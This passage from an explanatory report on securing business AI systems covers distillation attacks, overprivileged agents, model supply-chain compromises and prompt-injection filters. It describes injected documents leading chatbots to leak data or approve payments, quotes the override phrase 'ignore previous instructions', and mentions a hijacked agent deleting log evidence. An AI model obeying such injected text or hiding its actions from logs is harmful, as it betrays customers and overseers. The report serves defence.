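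Some of the copying also went through API keys stolen from legitimate companies. If Wexcombe leaked the key that its chatbot uses, a stranger could send queries through its account with the provider, even if Wexcombe's own system wasn't worth copying. OpenAI described similar routes in a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It said Chinese firms were using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around its restrictions.

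By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported, on early evidence, that new measures had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Besides bans and usage caps, the measures include software that blocks suspicious requests and tighter handling of Claude's written reasoning, which copiers value most, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports. Honest customers can be charged too. Anthropic puts false alarms below 0.1%, which, if the rate is per request, would still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones.

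All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them and also a political one, since it uses the cases to argue for export controls. A provider can also count only the copying it detects, so a campaign that got past the new measures unnoticed would make the reduction look larger than it was. Clubic adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

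*Caliber* is more pessimistic about detection in general, because detection only lets a company cut an account off. The MiniMax case only partly supports this view. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges. Copiers can also change targets. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (December 2026), summarising a report in The Information, said that Google had become the main target after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

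Wexcombe has an easier job than Anthropic because it has a signed contract with every broker and knows roughly how many claims each one handles. A brokerage with 30 claims a week doesn't need 200 queries a day. With a limit of 20, the thief would need nearly seven years to collect the 50,000 scores.

### What the AI system itself may reach

An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, has accounts and permissions of its own. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) calls these non-human identities and says that fewer than half of organisations actively secure them. An agent often has more permissions than it needs because an engineer gave it a broad account to get it working and never reduced its permissions afterwards.

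The remedy is least privilege, which Wexcombe already applies to its chatbot's database account. Permissions also need checking together. Reading uploaded documents, looking up customers and sending email are each reasonable for a chatbot, but the combination lets a stranger use a document to make the chatbot email a customer's details outside the company. Wexcombe could let the chatbot email only the address already on the customer's file.

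Short-lived credentials limit the damage when one leaks. The chatbot might receive a token that covers one customer's record and expires when the conversation ends. This gives little protection against an attacker who controls the machine that requests the tokens, because the attacker can request another.

A business can have a person approve each costly action. For example, the chatbot might be allowed to refund up to £200 on its own, while a member of staff must approve anything larger. The approver should see the payee and amount recorded by the payment system, because an attacker who has misled the chatbot may also have influenced its summary of the request. Someone could still ask for ten refunds of £199, so the payment system also needs a limit on the daily total. If staff have to approve 300 refunds a day, they will soon approve them without reading them.

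Some products leave such limits to the user. *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a service that lets AI agents trade cryptocurrency on customers' accounts. The service has no built-in loss limit, but customers can set their own limits on a subaccount.

### The hijacked tool at Binance

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, partly by going through one of the exchange's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

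*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, is based on Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the team that developed the exchange's wallets installed a tampered program. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code during a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), in The Block, reports that on one of those machines they found a permission to deploy containers, packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used that permission to run the script that began the theft.

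People disagreed early on about how much AI had to do with the theft. The day after it, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI had been used. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Cyber Heist*, described the theft as part of the growing risk from attackers who use AI, but their specific evidence was of automated money laundering. Binance's report then listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

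Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, took a middle position. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Segal told the Jerusalem Post that the new element was the use of the victim's AI tool. The infected installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions did not require AI.

Segal's reading fits the published facts best, but those facts leave a large gap. *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, a news report carried by HeadTopics, pointed out that Binance did not specify what the tool was or how it gave the attackers control of the laptops. The attackers might have used prompt injection, or they might have typed ordinary commands into a tool that had too much access. A business would need different defenses in each case. Either way, a tool available on one engineer's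 computer helped the attackers take over two colleagues' machines, and it is hard to see why it needed that much access.

The deployment permission is the other weak point. If the credential behind it had expired within the hour, the attackers could not have waited nine days to use it, but they controlled the developer's computer and might have obtained a fresh one. Requiring a second person to approve any new software near the wallets would probably have been a greater obstacle. Guarding the keys more closely would not have helped, because no keys had leaked and Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals, as Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National.

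Binance also lost time revoking access. The Straits Times reports that the company had to create new procedures to revoke authorisations during the theft, and that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A firm that gives an agent access to payments should rehearse revoking that access.

### AI tools that staff use without permission

None of these controls apply to a tool the firm doesn't know about. Wexcombe's marketing team gave its AI writing assistant access to a shared mailbox by clicking "allow" on a consent screen. The assistant's maker now holds an access token for that mailbox, and anyone who breaks into the maker's systems may be able to use it.

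In April 2026, attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and used it to reach the internal systems of Vercel, a web infrastructure company that may or may not have approved the tool. According to OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), the breach exposed credentials, and Vercel's customers in the cryptocurrency business had to replace their API keys.

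The industry calls unapproved use shadow AI. IBM (2025) surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, and one in five reported a breach due to shadow AI. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use. Of those with an AI governance policy, 34% regularly audited for unapproved tools, or about one in eight of all those surveyed. Breaches cost firms with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average than firms with little or none. Shadow AI may not have caused all of that difference, because a firm that doesn't know what its staff have installed is probably careless in other ways too.

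Wexcombe's simplest defence is a setting in its mail system that stops staff from connecting outside applications without an administrator's approval. The firm can also look for AI subscriptions in expense claims and for AI services in its network logs. These measures will miss an employee who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal phone. Staff are less likely to do that if the firm offers them an approved tool about as good as the chatbot.

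### What IBM's figures can support

A widely repeated statistic about access controls comes from IBM's surveys. In the 2025 survey, which covered breaches from March 2024 to February 2025, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they had no AI access controls. Another 8% didn't know whether they had had such a breach. The 2026 survey covered 602 organisations with breaches from March 2025 to February 2026. Over 20% reported an AI breach, and IBM says 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls.

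The percentages come from fairly few firms. In 2025, 13% of 600 firms, or 78, had AI breaches, and only two or three of those had controls. In 2026, about 10 of 120 had them. With groups of this size, the fall from 97% to 92% in the share without controls could easily be chance.

The larger problem is that neither percentage has a comparison group. If nearly every firm lacks AI access controls, then nearly every firm with an AI breach will lack them too, even if the controls are worthless. The usual comparison is an odds ratio. Among firms with an AI breach in 2026, 92% lacked controls and 8% had them, so the odds of lacking them were 92/8, or 11.5. Dividing this by the odds for firms without an AI breach gives the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that lacking controls was equally common in both groups.

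| Firms without an AI breach that lack controls | Their odds of lacking controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.9 |
| 92% | 11.5 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.6 |

So the 92% figure could occur if controls work very well, if they do nothing, or even if firms with controls were breached more often.

The first row uses another figure from IBM's page, where only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If that describes the whole sample, a fifth of the sample had AI breaches, and 92% of those firms lacked controls, then about 52% of the firms without AI breaches also lacked them (0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 52% = 60%). The odds ratio would then be 10.6, which is a strong association.

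The comparison assumes that the two questions meant the same thing, and they may not have. One figure is about *using* access controls and the other is about lacking *proper* ones. A manager whose chatbot recently leaked customer records is likely to say its controls weren't proper, whatever they were. Firms with AI access controls probably also have better security in general, which could account for some of the difference. The sample includes only firms that suffered a breach of some kind, so a firm whose controls stopped every attack could not appear in it. IBM sponsored the research and sells security products.

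Many of the attacks described here depend on an account with too much access, so access controls probably make a difference. That is a better reason to adopt them than the 92% figure.

### What the records can prove

Software writes most access records automatically, which makes them more useful to an inspector than a policy document. Wexcombe should be able to produce a list of accounts and their permissions, the issue and expiry dates of its keys, the gateway's log, and the approvals for large refunds.

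The inspector can then check these records against others. Comparing the accounts with the payroll would show whether former employees can still log in. If the model's server answered 41,000 requests last month and the gateway forwarded 38,000, then 3,000 requests reached the server by another route. Refusals in the log are good evidence that a limit works, while a year without any suggests that somebody set the limit too high or switched it off. The inspector can also send a request with an expired token to see whether the system refuses it.

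A log shows which credential was used, but someone other than its owner may have used it. The Binance attackers used one developer's credentials on another developer's computer, so a log that recorded only the account name would have led investigators to an innocent engineer. Logs that also record the device, the network address and other details of each request can support stronger conclusions. Anthropic says it used such details to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and to match the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems, which supports Anthropic's account, but outsiders can't examine the logs to check the match themselves.

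The logs also have to go back far enough. A thief who keeps to 200 queries a day for 250 days would look like a busy broker in any single month, so Wexcombe would need most of a year's records to see that the claims were invented. The marketing team's writing assistant won't appear in the gateway's log, so the inspector would have to look for it in the mail system's list of connected applications or the company card statements.

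## Checking suppliers of models, software and AI services

Wexcombe can limit what its chatbot does in the customer database, but other companies protect the model that writes the replies and the servers that run it, and Wexcombe can't inspect either. For a firm that buys its AI, choosing and checking suppliers is the main way to secure the parts outside its own network.

A system built in-house still contains parts from outside suppliers that need checking. The fraud model began as a free download, and the program that trains it relies on dozens of free software libraries. Wexcombe has no contract with the people who made the original model or the libraries and can't send them questions, so its data scientists have to check the files themselves.

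### Listing the components

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. For the fraud model, Wexcombe's list would give the public model's publisher, exact version and hash, along with the training file and every software library with its version number. For the chatbot, it would name the vendor, the company whose language model the vendor rents, and anyone else who stores the conversations.

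The list is most useful when a component turns out to be dangerous. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026), whose software passes a firm's requests on to many AI providers, could tell its users that its product was unaffected because it never installs that package. A firm without a list would have had to search its computers for it.

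The list also has to cover indirect components, because one library often installs others. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that LiteLLM can be installed this way, for example as part of a toolkit for building agents. A firm can therefore run it without anyone there having chosen it.

A bill of materials lists what is in a package but not which download site supplied it, so it doesn't prove where a copy came from (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026). Suppliers also write the lists for their own products and can leave things out. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) describes AI-specific bills of materials as still emerging, so a buyer who asks for one may get an ordinary software list that omits the model.

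### How a model file can run code

A model consists of numbers, which do nothing on their own, but many model files also contain instructions. The best-known such format is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. To save a complicated object, Python writes a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it. When somebody opens the file, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. One fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and another takes that function and its inputs off the stack and runs it.

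An ordinary file uses these instructions to rebuild the layers of the model. A malicious file can use them to call the function that passes commands to the operating system, with a command the attacker chose. The command can run while the file is opening, before the model makes any predictions, and it has the permissions of whoever opened the file. If one of Wexcombe's data scientists opened such a file, the attacker could read the claims database through that person's account.

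Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold only data in a fixed layout. They have no instruction for fetching or running a function, so opening a file can't run one unless the program reading it has a bug. The Australian Signals Directorate says such formats rarely have significant downsides and recommends them wherever possible. However, the model's weights may still contain a backdoor, and the download may include a separate installation script that does run.

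Qin and colleagues found pickle files on 9.3% of 10,023 popular model pages created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. These included pages from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Pickle used to be far more common. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used it in 2023, although the study behind that estimate may have counted differently. Older files also remain popular. *PickleFuzzer* cites another study in which monthly downloads from pages with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

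A firm that needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a loader that works out a suitable list for each software library. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones. A data scientist whose model won't load may well turn off the restriction.

### What scanners find and miss

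Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones. Most scanners are static, meaning they read a file's instructions without running them and compare the function names with a list of dangerous ones. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a scanner that instead opens each model on an isolated machine, runs it on made-up input and records the model's requests to the operating system.

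Ali and Case used it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,600. They describe only two of these as real-world malware, and many of the others were presumably experiments by security researchers. Ali and Case then tried four static scanners on the same 41 models. The right-hand column below comes from a separate test on harmless models.

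| Scanner | Malicious models found (of 41) | Harmless models wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 0 |

The perfect score in the last row means little, because the 41 models are the ones ModelShield found. Ali and Case also ran the static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 of them, and a manual check confirmed that 8 were malicious, so about one flag in 70 was right. ModelShield had found 5 of the 8. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the true total would be about 65 rather than 41, though eight models are too few for a reliable estimate.

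The results also depend on what counts as malicious. In the separate test, ModelShield missed 37 of 84 files labelled malicious, but 23 of the 37 did no harm when run, and most of those only printed a message. A static scanner would still flag the unexpected code, which seems reasonable for a file that is supposed to contain a model. False alarm rates also vary with the choice of models. PickleScan wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless models in Ali and Case's test but 25% in Qin and colleagues' test.

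Static scanners miss dangerous functions that aren't on their lists and code inside packaging they can't open. When Ali and Case tested one common file type with five kinds of compression, none of the four static scanners found the harmful code in any of the compressed files. Run-time scanners detect only what a model does during the test, so they can miss code that waits for a particular date or input.

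One of the two real pieces of malware gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had been on Hugging Face for three days, with 108 downloads, and the site's scanners had not flagged it. The page presented it as a language model of about 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes, a mismatch that anyone comparing the two sizes would have noticed.

Wexcombe's data scientists could choose Safetensors files where they exist and first open any other model file on a machine that stores no passwords and has no internet connection. They could then save the model's weights in a safe format and delete the original file. None of these scanners checks the weights for a backdoor. That requires the kind of trigger search that Hughes and colleagues tested.

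### What a signature proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. The publisher's software lists the hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list. The buyer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the holder of the publisher's key signed these files and nobody has changed them since.

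Checking the publisher's signature on a model would catch a file that somebody had swapped on a download site. As with hashed training data, it wouldn't catch a problem that was already there when the publisher signed the model, such as a backdoor.

Signatures also help only if buyers check them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that enforcing the check at download is still manual.

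Many people also run a different file from the one the publisher signed. To fit a large language model on ordinary computers, they use a compressed copy, usually made by a third party, that stores each number less precisely. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the signature on the original doesn't cover this copy. The third party could add a backdoor and sign the copy with its own key, and that signature would also be valid.

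A buyer can check a compressed copy of a model by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded pages offering such copies, and none recorded everything needed to do this. They then tried it with four pages that disclosed more than most, but couldn't reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details alone. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem by publishing a few more details. Until they do, a careful buyer can download the signed original and compress it in-house.

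### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

Attackers distributed malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, and a signature check could have helped only the first time. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it often runs alongside the keys to a firm's AI providers, cloud accounts and databases. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

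The March attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM had not set Trivy to a specific version, so a compromised version ran automatically. Every step, including the scan, had access to the company's release passwords. The attackers took them and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. According to PyPI (2026), the malware collected passwords and sensitive files and sent them to an outside server.

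PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, but Help Net Security reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later linked the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

These uploads bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process. If the company had signed its releases with a key the attackers couldn't reach, buyers who checked signatures would have rejected the malicious versions. LiteLLM began signing its container images soon afterwards.

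The October attack went through the release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when somebody at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a login token that gave owner access to the company's GitHub account, and so control of all its code. The platform's agents used this token to propose code changes, which needs far fewer permissions.

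The attacker used the owner's token to obtain two engineers' tokens. A release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release process at a malicious copy of the code, then used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway.

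LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A buyer who checked only the signature would have accepted it. But the build record listed the source as "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI". A person would probably have missed the extra hyphen, but software that compared the recorded source with the expected one would have caught it.

A firm could have avoided both attacks more simply by pinning the versions it installed and waiting three days before moving to a new one. In October, the malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours and the container images were available for about two and a half. The firm would have needed to pin each version by hash or exact number, because labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image while it was available.

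New releases often repair security holes, so a policy of waiting to install them needs an exception for urgent fixes. Waiting protects a firm only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime. A firm that installed the October version had to replace every credential on the affected machines, because the attackers might already have had its passwords and updating the software wouldn't have fixed that.

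### Contract terms and notice of incidents

A firm that buys a service cannot scan its files or delay its releases. Salesloft's customers were in this position in 2025. They had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites, to their Salesforce accounts, which stored their sales and support records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, says that intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections.

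Between 8 and 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The tokens gave them the access that customers had granted to Drift, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

No scan or signature check would have revealed this. A list of connected applications and their permissions would have helped more if someone had used it to remove access the chatbot didn't need. An alert for unusually large downloads might have limited the loss.

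The first notice to customers was also incomplete. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancelled the old tokens. Salesloft didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google publicly warned of the theft on 26 August. Until then, customers who had only Salesloft's notice had little reason to search their records for missing data.

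Wexcombe's contract with its chatbot vendor could set a deadline for notice, such as 24 hours after the vendor first suspects a breach. It could also require the vendor to say which credentials to cancel, which data the intruder may have reached and where to find the relevant logs. The vendor should also have to correct earlier notices that prove wrong. LiteLLM's early updates in October, for example, contained assumptions that its investigation later disproved. Even a strict clause takes effect only once the vendor suspects a breach, and intruders first got into Salesloft about five months before the announcement.

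Contracts also govern how suppliers use data. The contractor that built Wexcombe's damage estimator still has a copy of the old claims. The contract should specify whether the contractor may use them to train a model for another insurer, which subcontractors can see them, which countries they may be stored in and when the contractor must delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to find out most of this before they start. Wexcombe would struggle to detect a breach from outside, so it should remove names and number plates before sending any data.

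### Changes after the purchase

A supplier may change its product after passing Wexcombe's checks. The chatbot vendor can quickly switch to another language model, and the firm that stores Wexcombe's documents can add an AI assistant that reads all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to ask about AI features that suppliers add to existing products. Wexcombe's contracts could require suppliers to give notice of such changes. Wexcombe could then update the bill of materials and repeat its tests before customers use the new version.

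Somebody also has to follow suppliers' security notices. LiteLLM discovered the October release at about 13:00 UTC and had removed it everywhere by 14:20, so a user who heard that afternoon could still replace passwords before the thieves had used them all. When a contract ends, Wexcombe should cancel the supplier's tokens, because a thief could use them to reach the customer database even if the supplier no longer does.

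### Supplier questionnaires

Buyers often learn about a supplier's internal practices from a security questionnaire, in which the supplier reports on itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes questions a buyer could copy into one, such as "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" The supplier could answer at any of the four levels of a claim, from a written policy to a filter that caught planted records. Unless the question specifies the level, a supplier that wants the sale has an incentive to give the most impressive answer it can defend.

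LiteLLM's case suggests that a supplier's honest answers may reveal little. Suppose a customer had sent the company a questionnaire on 1 October 2026. LiteLLM could truthfully have said that it signed its releases. If asked about approval, it could have described the special account and the device in the office, but that answer would have gone out of date within three weeks. It would probably also have said that it cancels exposed keys, because staff had marked the key from May for cancellation. A request for a list of exposed keys with their cancellation dates would have been more likely to reveal the gap.

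Suppliers can now use language models to draft replies to buyers' questions from policies and earlier questionnaires. This saves a lot of work when many customers ask similar questions in different words. But a model that works from the security handbook has only the information in the handbook, so it tends to produce fluent answers about policy even when the question was about practice. If nobody who runs the system reads the draft, an outdated sentence can go to every customer. If buyers also use AI to read the replies, an answer may pass from one company to the other without any engineer having seen it. Buyers can make this harder by asking for a configuration export or a dated test report, and some also ask for an independent certificate.

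In DSIT's breaches survey, only 15% of UK businesses said they review the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 6% said they review their wider supply chain. Among large firms, 48% said they review immediate suppliers. These figures cover suppliers of every kind, so the share that checks an AI supplier's models or training data is probably lower. A "review" could also mean anything from inspecting a supplier to collecting a form without reading it.

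Size explains some of the difference between firms. A large bank can make a chatbot vendor answer 200 questions and change its contract, while a small firm usually has to accept standard terms or go elsewhere. The 6% figure is more worrying for AI, because the weak point can be several steps up the supply chain. If Wexcombe's chatbot vendor used LiteLLM, a flaw in Trivy could have exposed Wexcombe's customers in March, and a review of immediate suppliers would have covered only the vendor.

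## Filtering, monitoring and testing AI systems in use

Even if every supplier passes Wexcombe's checks, a customer can still upload a PDF with hidden instructions. Protection then depends on what the insurer does while the system is running, including filtering, monitoring, testing and being able to stop the system.

### What a "firewall for AI" does

Vendors sell filters for language models as "firewalls for AI", and some firms use the phrase in survey answers about their AI security. These filters read each message or document on its way to the model and either block it or pass it on. They can also check the model's replies before the user sees them. Unlike an ordinary firewall, which relies on exact facts such as the address a connection comes from, they have to classify text by its meaning.

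The simplest filters apply a list of rules, such as blocking any message that contains "ignore previous instructions". In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a rule-based filter that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in an ordinary test set. It also flagged 23% of the harmless questions in a set about security, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks.

The usual alternative is a classifier, a model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers.

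Filters also strike this balance differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested models on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. On raw web pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and wrongly flagged 4%. A small filter that the researchers trained for the job did better than both, catching 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1.4% of the clean pages. However, its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the researchers converted the same pages to a simpler text format. It had also trained on pages from the same collection, so it would probably do worse on Wexcombe's documents.

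Adjusting the threshold can't fix a filter that gives harmless messages the same scores as attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained. No threshold both did well on the ordinary test and wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless security-related questions from public collections. When they trained one detector five times, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, so a firm can't safely keep its old threshold after the vendor retrains the filter.

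The false alarm rate also depends on the subject of the text. Two of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts but almost no harmless medical ones. An insurer's correspondence is full of legal language, so the average rate in a vendor's brochure may be far too low for Wexcombe. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that one off-the-shelf product flagged harmless content more often than attacks (13.6% versus 9.8%).

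### A hundred attacks in a million requests

When attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms are false, as with filters for poisoned training data. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. The filter will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

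Fewer than one alarm in 100 comes from a real attack, and the filter misses five attacks. The second row of the table shows this filter, and the other rows show what might happen at lower and higher thresholds.

| Attacks caught | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
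| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 29% |

A buyer should therefore look at the false alarm rate before the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms without removing any false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection unchanged, would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

Whether staff can cope depends on how quickly the requests arrive. At two minutes each, checking all the alarms at the 95% setting would take about 336 hours. If Wexcombe's chatbot gets a million requests a year, staff would have 28 alarms a day to check, which is about an hour's work, and would see a real attack roughly every four days. A large bank that gets a million requests a day would need more than 40 people who did nothing else. In both firms, a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms is likely to dismiss the next alarm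 too, even if it is real. Sorting the alarms by what the system tried to do next would help, so that a flagged message followed by a request for another customer's record goes to the top.

The filter could block flagged messages automatically, but then about 10,000 honest requests would fail. Shire and Kim point out that such a block is final, because the message never reaches the model. Wexcombe could instead cut off the chatbot's access to the customer database for the rest of the conversation after an alarm, but still let it answer general questions.

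Most flagged pages in real traffic were also false alarms. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million web pages that a working browser agent's classifier had flagged or simple text rules had matched. Three language models then judged the pages and classed only 5.3%, about 1 in 19, as real injections. That share is much higher than in the worked example. The models may have misjudged some pages, so the true share could be somewhat different.

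### The case for keeping filters

Filters that do well on fixed tests do much worse against attackers who adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including a filter, let through up to 50% of adapted attacks in a set of 40 vulnerable cases.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which is data, but a language model has no such boundary to enforce. He advises firms to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every precaution, and to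 limit the damage a successful attack can do. If a firm can't accept the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model. He also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

People who recommend filters largely accept that attackers can get past them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang acknowledge this and include filters as one layer alongside fixed limits on what the system may do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), also recommends several layers of filtering. The NCSC co-wrote that guidance, so its position is better read as a warning about relying on filters than as advice against buying them.

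Evidence also suggests that a separate filter can catch attacks the working model misses. Chen and colleagues gave models a task on a page containing an injection, then separately asked the same models whether the page contained one. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed the injection, it recognised the attack when asked only to check for one. Screening with their small filter was also fairly cheap, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large commercial models.

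Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter misses 20% of attacks, a second safeguard misses 10%, and the misses are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. Two filters trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same attacks. The limit on Wexcombe's database account doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so clever phrasing can't defeat it.

Checks on replies can be similarly exact. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. It reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a check on outgoing replies, written in ordinary program code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The defender knew the secrets in advance, which makes such a check much easier. Wexcombe could block any reply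 containing a policy number that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer, but that check wouldn't stop the chatbot from promising a refund it shouldn't.

A firm that says it has an AI firewall should be able to show that all traffic passes through it, whether it blocks attacks or only records them, how often it flags the firm's own harmless traffic, and what staff did about last month's alarms. Test results should also compare attack success rates with and without the filter. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 0.3% of the time with no added defence. If a vendor put a filter in front of that model and the filter stopped nothing, the vendor could still truthfully report that 99.7% of attacks failed.

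### Logs that can explain an incident

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer the wrong windscreen excess. A record of the conversation won't show whether the model made a mistake or somebody had planted a false page in the document collection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend also logging the model version, retrieved documents, details of each tool call, filter scores and any human approvals. Wexcombe could then use the document's identifier to find the cause in minutes.

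Businesses can also use logs to detect an attack before it succeeds. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Wexcombe's database rejected requests for other policyholders' addresses, which should have set off an alert.

An accurate log can still mislead the people who review it. ASD's ACSC describes an attacker who manipulates a purchasing agent with broad permissions into approving payments. The log records a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays discovery. A better log would also identify the person or document that prompted each action. The guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, because an attacker who controlled an agent could use that access to delete the evidence.

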